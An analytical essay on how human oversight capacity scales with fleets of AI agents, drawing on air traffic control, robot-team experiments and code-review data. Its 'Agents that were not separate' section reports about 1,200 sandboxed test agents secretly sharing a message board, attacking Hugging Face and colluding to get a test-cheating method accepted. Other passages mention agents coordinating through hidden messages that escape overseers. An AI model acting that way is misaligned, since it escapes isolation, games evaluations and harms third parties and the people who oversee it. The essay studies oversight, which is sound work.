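Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, divide oversight into steering an agent before it acts, monitoring it in real time and auditing it afterwards. A controller has to monitor an aircraft for as long as it is in the sector, but an overseer of agents can often skip the monitoring. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them at one company. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, so they could let an agent run and then review its finished work.

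When the check comes at the end of a task, an agent's share of the overseer's time depends on how often it finishes:

share per agent = decision time / (running time + decision time)

In Danjou's *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, a chief executive describes running 5 to 20 agents at once on marketing, sales, personnel policy and data. Each finishes in a couple of minutes and comes back for a decision. Suppose each decision takes 30 seconds (an invented figure) and each agent runs for two minutes. One agent then takes up 20% of his time, and four take up 80%. He finds three or four agents pleasant to run, but past his limit he loses track of what they are doing and approves emails he hasn't really read.

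An agent that ran for 20 minutes between 30-second decisions would need only 2.4% of his time, and he could keep about 33 such agents running. But 20 minutes of work usually takes longer to check than two minutes of work, so the gain depends on tasks that are slow to do and quick to verify. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal on legal accountability for agents, cites Zhu and colleagues' finding that oversight scales worst when tasks are easy to perform and hard to verify.

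Nobody can check hundreds of agents in detail. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) therefore treats oversight as choosing which agents to scrutinize, with a way for agents to pass decisions up to a person. This lowers the average time a person spends on each agent, but an agent that goes wrong without asking for help may get no attention.

### Clashes over files, records and goals

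Several coding agents often work on one code base. Each changes its own copy and then submits a pull request, a set of changes that someone has to merge into the main version. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, describe three ways two requests can clash. Both may change the same lines, which the merging software detects. They may merge cleanly but produce code that doesn't compile, for instance when one agent adds a required input to a function and another writes code that calls it without that input. Or the merged program may run but do the wrong thing because the two changes rest on contradictory assumptions.

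Xu and colleagues tried to merge 716 pairs of agents' pull requests, one pair per repository, that had been open at the same time. The merge failed for 19.8% of pairs from the same agent product and 41.7% of pairs from different products. These figures count only clashes that the merging software detects. Two agents of the same product can have different overseers, so the comparison doesn't measure how often work under different overseers clashes. The data end in July 2025, and newer tools may avoid more clashes.

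If a fifth of all pairs clash, ten open pull requests produce nine clashes and twenty produce 38. Conflicts between aircraft in a fixed volume of airspace grow in the same way. But the rate is an average over many repositories, and a large, well-divided code base may have a much lower one. A change can also clash with work that others have already merged. In Ogenrwot and Businge's dataset *AgenticFlict* (2026), 27.67% of more than 107,000 pull requests from agents conflicted with the code they were meant to merge into. Neither study measured how much time people spent on the clashes, and agents can resolve some of them.

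Agents that write to different customers have little to conflict over, so the number of pairs hardly matters. But agents whose tasks look unrelated can still conflict if they share a record or a budget. Airia, which sells software for managing agents, gives the example of two agents that update the same customer record, where one overwrites the other's changes and neither detects it. Two agents could also promise discounts to different customers from the same budget, and an overseer who looked at either offer alone would find nothing wrong. Whether agents are independent therefore depends on the records, money and permissions they share, which the subject of their tasks doesn't reliably show.

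### Handing over a task and agreeing about it

An aircraft has to be handed off when it leaves its sector, but a task can stay with the same overseer until it is finished, even if the organisation hires more overseers. Some handoffs remain, for example when a shift ends. *Agentic Coding Needs an Air Traffic Control Shift Model* (Schwab, 2026) recommends that overseers leave notes on unresolved risks, assumptions and the conditions for undoing a change. Taking over half-finished code probably takes longer than taking over a sector, because the overseer has to learn why the agent chose its approach, while a controller can see the aircraft on the screen.

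Organisations create many more handoffs when they divide oversight by stage, with one person approving the plan, another the result and a third the legal side. This is like cutting a sector across the traffic flow. Suppose that each task needs three minutes of decisions, and that everyone who works on it must first spend a minute reading the notes. An overseer with 48 minutes of working time in the hour gets through 12 tasks. If overseers split the decisions on every task equally, two get through about 19 tasks, four about 27 and eight about 35. No number of them could reach 48 tasks an hour, because at that rate reading the notes would fill everyone's time. If each overseer took whole tasks instead, eight would get through 96.

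Dividing oversight by stage can still be worthwhile, because one person may not have all the skills and a second person may catch a mistake. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe arrangements in which an operator monitors single outputs, a specialist reviews borderline cases and a compliance officer watches how the staff and the developers communicate. They argue that such a division needs explicitly assigned tasks and responsibilities.

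Overseers also have to settle conflicts between their agents. With code, the order of merging often settles them, since the first change merged stands and the other agent redoes its work. Like the priority rules in flight-centric control, this means the overseers don't have to discuss the conflict. It works less well when the agents have incompatible goals. In 26.8% of the conflicts that Xu and colleagues recorded, one agent had deleted a file that the other had modified. The two overseers may then have to agree on whether the file should exist.

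### When capacity keeps pace with the number of overseers

The workload equation for sectors has a simple equivalent here. Suppose n overseers share K agents, each agent takes a share a of one overseer's time, and each pair of agents takes a share b. The team is at its limit when

aK + bK(K − 1)/2 = 0.8n

The limit of 0.8 comes from air traffic control, and overseers may be able to work closer to 100% when their agents can wait.

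If the agents are independent, b is zero and K equals 0.8n/a, so twice as many overseers can handle twice as many agents. The total also grows in proportion to the number of overseers if agents interact only with others under the same overseer and each new overseer brings a separate code base or set of customers. The square-root law applies when every agent can clash with every other and there are enough agents for the second term to dominate.

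Clashes between agents with different overseers should cost more, as conflicts between two sector teams do. If the organisation assigns agents at random, the chance that a pair has different overseers is 1 − 1/n. If such a pair takes twice as much time in total, the equation becomes

aK + b(2 − 1/n)K(K − 1)/2 = 0.8n

The next table uses invented inputs. Each agent takes 5% of an overseer's time, and each pair takes 0.05%, or about 14 seconds of an eight-hour day. The figures are the number of agents the whole team can handle.

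| Overseers | Independent agents | Clashes only among each overseer's own agents | All agents may clash, same cost for every pair | All agents may clash, double cost between overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 32 | 30 | 28 | 27 |
| 4 | 64 | 60 | 51 | 46 |
| 8 | 128 | 120 | 89 | 75 |

In the last column, the second overseer adds 12 agents, and each of the last four adds about 7. A single overseer spends 75% of their time checking agents and 5% on clashes, while with eight overseers, each spends 47% on checking and 33% on clashes. As with small sectors, returns diminish because the mix of work changes. Doubling the fleet from 75 agents to 150 would take about 23 overseers.

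Fourteen seconds a day per pair is a low estimate for a shared code base. If a fifth of all pairs clashed once a day, that would leave only 72 seconds for each clash. If each pair took 0.5% of an overseer's time instead of 0.05%, one overseer could handle 11 agents and eight could handle only 32. The 5% per agent may be low too. According to VirtusLab's *Span of control = how many agents you can effectively supervise*, the engineer Addy Osmani says he can handle at most around five parallel agents. At a limit of 0.8, each agent would take 16% of his time, including any clashes.

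Eight overseers can handle 120 agents if clashes occur only among each overseer's own agents, but 75 if any two agents may clash and clashes between different overseers' agents take twice the work. The difference is what an organisation can gain by grouping agents that are likely to clash under one overseer, much as a flight-centric centre could group flights that are likely to conflict. A group too large for one person still has to be split, preferably so that the parts share as few files as possible.

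In this model another overseer always adds some capacity. If overseers also have to keep one another informed, however, adding more of them eventually reduces capacity. Suppose the agents are fully independent, but each overseer spends 5% of the working day, or 24 minutes, with each colleague. The team can then handle n(17 − n) agents, which is 16 for one overseer, 52 for four and 72 for eight. A ninth overseer adds nothing, and a tenth reduces the total to 70. Few teams would hold that many separate conversations, but regular meetings that get longer as the team grows have a similar effect.

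### Work that can wait

Traffic managers can hold an aircraft on the ground before departure, but it can't stop in flight. An agent can usually stop at any point, so when an overseer falls behind, the immediate result is often idle agents instead of a loss of separation. The controllers' limit of 70 or 80% may therefore be too strict for overseers.

Letting reviews wait helps only if the overseer can catch up. *AI Space Physics* (2026) models the review backlog as last period's backlog plus new items minus the number people can review. If 100 items arrive each hour and people can review 90, the backlog grows by ten an hour.

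A shared queue gives a team of overseers an advantage that sector teams lack. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, treats their requests for a human decision like calls to a call centre, where any free operator can take the next one. The average wait is

mean wait = P / (cμ − λ)

where c is the number of overseers, μ is how many requests each can settle in an hour, λ is the number arriving per hour, and P is the chance that a request finds everyone busy. If a decision takes three minutes on average and 16 requests an hour arrive for each overseer, everyone is busy 80% of the time. With a separate queue for each person, the average request waits 12 minutes. If two people share a queue, the wait falls to about 5 minutes, and if eight share one, to 51 seconds.

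Pooling works only if any overseer can answer any agent's question. An overseer who receives 16 requests an hour has 3.75 minutes for each. If an unfamiliar task added one minute of reading to each three-minute decision, each request would take four minutes, and the overseers would fall further behind every hour. Pooling therefore suits short, uniform decisions, such as those on refund requests, but hardly suits decisions about changes to a complex program.

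Organisations can also choose which decisions reach a person, whereas air traffic controllers cannot decide that a type of conflict no longer needs their attention. When there are more requests than staff can handle, *SARC* allows for adding operators, changing the rule for what agents must refer, or refusing the action by default.

Clashing work can often be redone as well. If two agents write incompatible code, one can start again from the merged version, though this takes more computing time and another review. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not work for agents, particularly in unfamiliar situations or after irreversible actions. A paused agent can also block others if it has locked a file they need. When Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, had twenty agents coordinate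 through locks, their output fell to that of two or three.

The people who set up the work can also divide it in advance, which airspace designers can do only within the limits of where passengers want to fly. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler together without active human intervention. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, at one stage all the agents hit the same bug and their fixes collided, until a change to the tests gave each agent its own share of the files. Cursor also changed its arrangement and, according to Willison's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, ended up with planning agents that created tasks for worker agents.

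Access limits can enforce a partition. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* notes that a coding agent confined to its own directory doesn't need approval for every step. Other tools warn of clashes early, and *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) mentions one, Cassandra, that schedules tasks to reduce clashes. If such measures keep b close to zero, the number of agents people can oversee grows almost in proportion to the number of overseers.

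### Where agents are harder to oversee than aircraft

An airliner files a route and mostly keeps to it, so a controller can work out minutes ahead where two paths will cross. An AI agent chooses its steps as it works, so conflicts are harder to predict. An agent asked to fix a payment page may end up changing the login code while another agent is working on it, and the overseer may not find out until the changes fail to merge.

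Agents also lack a common separation standard. Controllers keep aircraft fixed minimum distances apart, which a computer can check. The closest equivalent for code is the merging software's test for overlapping lines, which would not catch the incompatible function call described above. For agents that negotiate with suppliers or answer customers, it isn't clear what a minimum distance would measure. Overseers therefore have to judge more pairs individually, which raises b.

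Pilots on one frequency can hear one another's calls, and the controller hears them all, but AI agents may exchange messages that no overseer reads. An overseer may therefore count two agents as independent when they are not. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact, lists among its priorities tools for detecting unexpected coordination, including coordination through hidden messages. It also warns that oversight built for single agents may not scale to large interacting populations.

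Fleets of agents can also grow much faster than an organisation can hire and train people to oversee them. An agent may start subagents to do parts of its task, whereas a sector receives only the flights that airlines schedule. MIT Sloan describes an analysis by Catalini in which the cost of automation falls steeply while people's capacity to verify results barely changes.

When that happens, overseers may give no sign of being overloaded. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), repeated approval requests make people scrutinize less and less, until they review by reflex, which can happen long before any particular failure gets through. A count of approvals per hour would still make the team look as if it were keeping up. Sector counts are crude, but a traffic manager who sees 20 aircraft forecast for a sector that can take 15 at least has a reason to act.

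Agents that monitor other agents could reduce the load on people. *Law at the Speed of AI* objects that the monitoring agents face the same risks as the agents they watch, and that monitoring identifies problems without preventing them. Automated checks may still reduce the time people spend on each agent, as automatic handoffs did for controllers, if people can rely on the checks enough to stop repeating them.

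### Versions of the air traffic control comparison

People who compare overseeing agents with air traffic control disagree about who or what the controller is. Schwab, a software consultant, thinks it is a person. He likens a developer with three running agents to a controller watching three radar screens, and wants companies to copy aviation's rules on rest and handoffs. For high-risk output, he proposes that a pair of people supervise a single area of work in one uninterrupted session of about two hours a day. Important work would then wait for much of the day, which is possible only because agents can wait.

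Airia's "traffic controller" is software that coordinates the agents. The maker of Cockpit, a program for running several coding sessions, compares the user's laptop to the controller and the AI to the pilot. Nisi (2026), in *Fleet*, calls his dashboard a control tower because it sorts coding agents by urgency, so the user can respond to them instead of checking each in turn. Adomaitis, writing for the Swedish research institute RISE, calls for control rooms that make the right things visible and allow pauses, and mentions a colleague who can have seven agent sessions open at once. Airia and the maker of Cockpit have products to sell, and none of these accounts shows how the work of oversight grows with the number of agents.

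Published criticism of the comparison with air traffic control is hard to find, but several works question assumptions behind it. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes a tool for supervising parallel coding agents that draws on research into how people supervise machines. Six participants in its studies described working with their agents in terms of managing people. The paper leaves open whether training in management practices would improve supervision, and calls for work on where that analogy fails. The same caution applies to borrowing from air traffic controllers, who work with trained pilots under shared rules.

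*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) distinguishes control, or acting directly on a system, from oversight, which is more indirect. Air traffic controllers mostly exercise control, issuing clearances that pilots follow. Reviewing an AI agent's finished code is mostly oversight, and the reviewer may find a problem only after the agent has built on it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people often can't keep up with agents in real time, and that having a human in the loop helps only if that person can independently see what is happening. Air traffic controllers can, because radar shows them where an aircraft is regardless of what its pilot reports. Someone overseeing an AI agent often starts from the agent's own summary and has to read files or records to confirm it. Checking more often takes more time per agent, so one person can oversee fewer agents.

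## Evidence from teams supervising robots, drones and software agents

The equations for overseers predict how many agents a team can handle as it grows. Testing that prediction requires comparing teams of different sizes, but few researchers have varied the number of supervisors. The closest experiments come from robotics, where one, two or three people controlled simulated robots or drones. Software companies and open-source projects have much larger records of real work, which show what happens to reviewers when AI agents write more code. However, nobody deliberately varied the number of reviewers.

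### One operator or two

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can serve the fan-out. In its simplest form,

fan-out = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

where neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably on its own, and interaction time is how long the person then needs to put it right. A robot that runs for nine minutes and needs one minute of attention gives a fan-out of ten. This is the inverse of the share of an overseer's time that each agent takes up, so the chief executive in the earlier example would have a fan-out of five. The formula describes one person, so it can't show what a second person adds.

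Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, compared 16 people working alone with 32 working in pairs as they used robots to search simulated buildings for bombs. Half of the individuals and half of the pairs had six bomb-sniffing robots, which needed close steering. The other half had the same six plus eight mine-sweeping robots, which could search an outdoor area by themselves. Both members of a pair saw the same map and could command any robot, but they could talk only through a chat window. The table shows totals for the first 20 minutes.

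| Measure | One operator | Two operators together |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs found, bomb-sniffers only | 5 | 7.1 |
| Robots in use at once, bomb-sniffers only | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Mines found, both types of robot | 28 | 30.5 |

Adding a second person raised the number of bombs found by 42% and the number of mines by 9%. Whetten and colleagues tested whether pairs found twice as many as individuals. For bombs, the shortfall from doubling was not statistically significant, but with eight individuals and eight pairs, the test could easily have missed a real shortfall.

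They attributed the small gains to a shortage of useful work, not to coordination overhead. There were only five buildings, and sending another robot into a building that already had one did little to speed up the search. Most of the mines lay near the entrances, so once someone had cleared those, the rest were harder to find. The mine count also does not include all of the second person's work, because pairs often divided the work by type. The partner who found more mines averaged 26, nearly as many as a person working alone. The other averaged 4 and often spent the time looking for bombs.

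The pairs had time to spare. With both types of robot, their members answered 42% more of the experimenters' questions during the task than people working alone, and rated their mental activity 36% lower. The number of robots stayed the same when the second person joined, so the pairs never reached their limit. Like traffic records from a quiet sector, the results can't show where that limit was.

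### Sharing robots or dividing them

Other experiments always used two people but varied how they divided the robots. With fixed assignment, each person controls particular robots, as a sector team controls its own airspace. With a shared pool, either person can take any robot that needs attention. Queueing theory predicts better performance from the shared pool, as it does for overseers who share a queue of requests.

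Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University ran experiments in which operators used simulated robots to search an office building for disaster victims. The operators watched the robots' cameras and marked each victim on a map. Operators working alone were at or over their limit with 12 robots when they had to steer them by setting points on the map. In *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control*, Lee, Chien and colleagues (2009) then gave 24 robots to pairs of operators. Pairs who took 12 robots each searched a slightly larger area than pairs who shared all 24, but found no more victims.

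*Teams for Teams* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2010) compared the two arrangements again and added robots that planned their own paths. Automatic planning helped, but the effects of team organisation were "equivocal". In the journal version, *Process and performance in human-robot teams*, Lewis, Lee and colleagues (2011) warned that automatic planning may have left operators less aware of what was happening around each robot.

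In *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Lewis and Chien looked more closely at the 30 pairs who shared the robots. Nobody had told these pairs how to work together. Eleven controlled all the robots jointly, 12 split them into two groups, and seven mixed the two approaches. The joint pairs found more victims and marked them more accurately than the pairs who split the robots, but they also missed more victims who appeared on camera.

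This looks like support for pooling, but eight of the 11 joint pairs had automatic path planning, compared with three of the 12 split pairs. Pairs with automatic planning found 15.9 victims on average, and pairs without it found 12.3. That difference alone would give the joint pairs a lead of about 1.7 victims, even if working jointly had no effect. A second test, which allowed for automation, found that how the pairs organised their work affected the number of victims found per area searched. However, the pairs chose their own method, so the more capable ones may have chosen to work jointly.

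Sharing also caused confusion. Operators in the shared pools later deleted nearly half of the marks they had made on the map, compared with about 16% for operators with their own robots. The experiment also provided little test of the pool's main advantage, which is that two people can share requests, because the self-steering robots covered as much ground without human help as with it and so created few requests.

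In *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey used the same simulation with 24 new pairs. Half of the pairs divided their 24 robots into "sectors", a term the researchers compared to air traffic control, and the other half shared the robots as a pool. Each pair worked three 25-minute sessions. The two groups did not differ significantly in victims found, victims missed or errors. People who shared robots rated their workload lower, and the busier partner in those pairs reported less strain than the busier partner in a divided pair, probably because the other could step in.

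Pools spent an average of 178 seconds of each session talking, or 12% of the time, against 53 seconds, or 4%, for divided pairs. Pools that talked more made fewer errors, so the conversation was not simply wasted. But the amount of talk strongly affects the best team size. In the earlier example with independent agents, overseers who spent 5% of their time with each colleague reached their highest total with eight or nine people. The total would peak at four people if each pair of colleagues needed 12%, and at 10 or 11 if each needed 4%. These estimates are rough, because the amount of talk varied widely between pairs and the operators could watch their screens while they talked. Gao and colleagues expected coordination to be harder in larger teams, but did not test any.

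They also built a computer model of the pairs, which reproduced the experimental results, and used it to test conditions the experiment had not covered. When victims turned up mostly among one person's robots, pairs sharing a pool could split the extra work, which pairs with divided robots could not do. When work arrived evenly, the pool's advantage disappeared, and one member slacking off could leave the workload less balanced than under fixed assignment. If the same holds for AI agents, a shared pool would help most where the number of decisions each group of agents needs is hard to predict.

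### Three operators and duplicated work

In *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey (2015) tested ten teams of three people, with each person controlling three simulated vehicles. Sixteen unidentified contacts appeared on a map during each session. A scouting vehicle had to identify each one as friendly or a threat, and then a second vehicle had to deliver aid or neutralise it. In some sessions each person controlled one type of vehicle, so every contact passed from the scout's operator to another person. In others each person had one vehicle of each type and could handle a contact alone. Every team tried both arrangements, with contacts arriving at steady and at irregular intervals.

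The specialised teams finished contacts sooner when arrivals were steady, and the teams with mixed vehicles did better only when arrivals were irregular. The equations for dividing oversight by stage would favour the mixed vehicles, because keeping a contact with one person saves a handoff. The paper reports a test statistic of 1.484 with a probability below 0.01, but with the stated sample that statistic would correspond to a probability of about 0.24. One of the two figures must be wrong, so the overall advantage of specialisation is uncertain.

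The mixed teams lost time because nobody had decided who would take each contact. Two or more operators would send vehicles to the same place, then type messages to resolve the clash. Mixed teams averaged 16.7 clashes per session, about one for each contact, while specialised teams averaged 9.8. In a second experiment, tools that showed operators what their teammates were doing reduced duplication and workload and improved performance. The display therefore caused part of the loss, and an allocator like the one in flight-centric control might have removed more of it.

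These robot experiments rarely required the machines to work together. Wang and colleagues mention the opposite extreme, in which steering two robots that jointly push a box takes all of an operator's attention. No team of several supervisors in these experiments had to manage machines that depended on each other in this way, although such dependence is what makes returns diminish in the equations for agents.

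### Review load at a software company

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a one-year target of doubling the pull requests each person merged, with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of the requests carried the company's label for work written by AI. The company roughly reached its target after ten months. The table shows how review changed over the same period.

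| Measure | Before the target | By spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Total pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

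Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and reviewers handled the increase mostly by approving more requests without comment. Such approvals roughly doubled per reviewer, while the median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout the period. The company also let automated reviewers do part of the work.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what the extra reviewers contributed. If total requests rose 3.1-fold and the commented share fell from 39% to 21%, the number of commented requests rose about 1.7-fold. He and colleagues also give a higher starting share, 48%, for the peak month among merged requests, which would lower the increase to 1.4-fold. The number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so careful review grew about in proportion to the number of reviewers, with no clear sign of diminishing returns between those two points.

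That is weak evidence of proportional growth. The median request nearly doubled in length, from 35 changed lines to 61, so a comment in 2026 may reflect more reading than one in 2025, or a less careful reading of more code. Three commented reviews a month also leave most of a developer's time for other work. The reviewers were developers whose own output had doubled, so writing code may have left them less time for review. If so, the limit came from how the company divided people's time rather than from how many people can usefully review.

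Adding reviewers did not bring careful review back to its earlier speed. Before the rise in AI-written code, 90% of the requests that received a human comment were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Delays across all requests shrank again because a growing share skipped human review. He and colleagues did not vary the number of reviewers independently of the volume of code, so their data can't be used to estimate how much slower the queue would have been without the extra reviewers, or how many more would have cleared it.

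The company's headline measure, merged requests per person, did not reflect any of this. Developers later reversed about the same share of changes, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues consider these measures coarse because they miss incidents, hidden defects and code that becomes hard to maintain. An organisation could exceed what its overseers can check and see no effect on its output for months.

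AI-written requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Some of that time may have been waiting, so reviewers did not necessarily work 20% longer. The company bought AI tools without spending limits and had many new code repositories, so its output probably grew more than most firms' would, and its reviewers may also have been under more strain.

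### Review in open-source projects

Open-source records show a similar pattern, though studies differ on some details. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that many AI-written pull requests receive no review and that automated tools do a substantial part of the reviewing on the rest. An analysis of 278,790 review conversations found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. He and colleagues found no extra rounds at their company, though AI-written requests there drew about 9% more human comments and took longer to merge. The two results may be compatible, because colleagues at one firm can settle questions in person without leaving a record.

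*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations working on AI. It counts a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use were reviewed throughout the period. The rate for those with AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. The rate for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, fell below 30%.

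Much of the gap in review rates between fleet operators and other contributors predates the operators' agents. In early 2024, when the detection methods found no AI-written requests, only about 50% of the operators' work was reviewed, 30 percentage points below the rate for other contributors. The operators' rate has since fallen by at least 20 points. The measure also excludes any checking the operators did themselves, so it shows that a second person looks at less of their work, but not how well one person oversees a fleet.

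None of these review studies measured how often parallel agents' changes overlapped or how much reviewer time the clashes took. The merge-conflict rates reported earlier come from other projects, so they cannot be combined with these review figures to estimate what another overseer would add.

### Agents that were not separate

An incident in July 2026 shows how easily organisations can misjudge whether agents interact. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing agents' computer-security skills, with each agent in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Many of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

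About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages through an unauthorised shared board, according to UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, which reproduces part of METR's report. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents cooperated for days to get a method of cheating on the test accepted.

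An overseer who trusted the isolation would have treated the 1,200 agents as independent tasks, which means setting the work per pair of agents to zero in the equation for overseers. But 1,200 agents form about 719,000 pairs, and any of them could have been sharing information. Reading 70,000 of their messages at ten seconds each would have taken three or four people eight hours a day for the seven days that the investigators studied, and those people would first have had to know that the board existed.

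The incident shows that a plan to divide agents among overseers needs evidence that the groups are separate, such as a record of every channel through which the agents can communicate, because separate sandboxes were not enough to isolate these agents. The agents had an unusually strong reason to cooperate, since they were all working on the same test, and agents that serve separate customers may communicate much less. The published accounts do not compare staffing levels, so they do not show whether more overseers would have caught the problem sooner.

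### An experiment that could find the ceiling

The experiments with several supervisors used at most three people, and only Whetten and colleagues varied the number of supervisors while keeping the machines the same. Pairs are a poor test of the equations because the predictions are so close at that size that a small experiment could easily miss the difference. In the earlier table with invented inputs, two supervisors can handle 32 agents if the agents are independent, and 27 if any two agents can clash and clashes between agents with different supervisors take twice the work. With eight supervisors, the predictions are 128 and 75.

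A better experiment would use teams of one, two, four and eight people. Ten teams of each size would need 150 participants, preferably working developers with several days of practice instead of the 15 to 30 minutes of training that the robot studies gave. Each team would supervise coding agents under three arrangements:

- Each overseer's agents work on a separate code base.
- All the agents share one code base, and each overseer takes the agents that work on one part of it.
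- All the agents share one code base, and the experimenters assign them to overseers at random.

The experimenters would add agents until the team reached its limit. They would need enough tasks to keep every overseer busy, because a shortage of useful work spoiled the comparison between one robot operator and two. They would also need a fixed standard of checking, because the reviewers studied by He and colleagues looked less closely when they had more requests. The experimenters could plant known faults in the agents' work, including pairs of changes that fail only in combination, and define a team's capacity as the largest number of agents at which it still catches nine faults in ten. They would use recordings to measure the time spent on checking, clashes, handoffs and conversation, and logs of the agents' messages to check whether the separate groups really were separate.

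If returns diminished, the gain per person would shrink at each step. If they turned negative, a team of eight would handle fewer agents than a team of four. If capacity fell, the recordings would help to show whether conversation or clashes took up the time. The third arrangement should perform worst. If it did no worse than the first, the equations would be overstating how much clashes between overseers reduce capacity.

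Larger teams are easier to study in simulation. Goodrich, one of the researchers in the one-or-two-operator study, has worked on a comparison of two ways to organise people who guide swarms of robots, a hierarchy and a network in which everyone can talk to everyone. The people are simulated too, so their communication time is an input to the model, and for AI agents that time is one of the main unknowns.

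A company could run a less controlled version on its own work by choosing some repositories at random, giving them extra reviewers for a few months, and comparing how long careful reviews took and what share of requests received one. The company that He and colleagues studied had 364 active repositories and already kept the necessary records. Randomly adding one, two or four reviewers to each chosen repository would show whether the fourth reviewer shortened the queue as much as the first.
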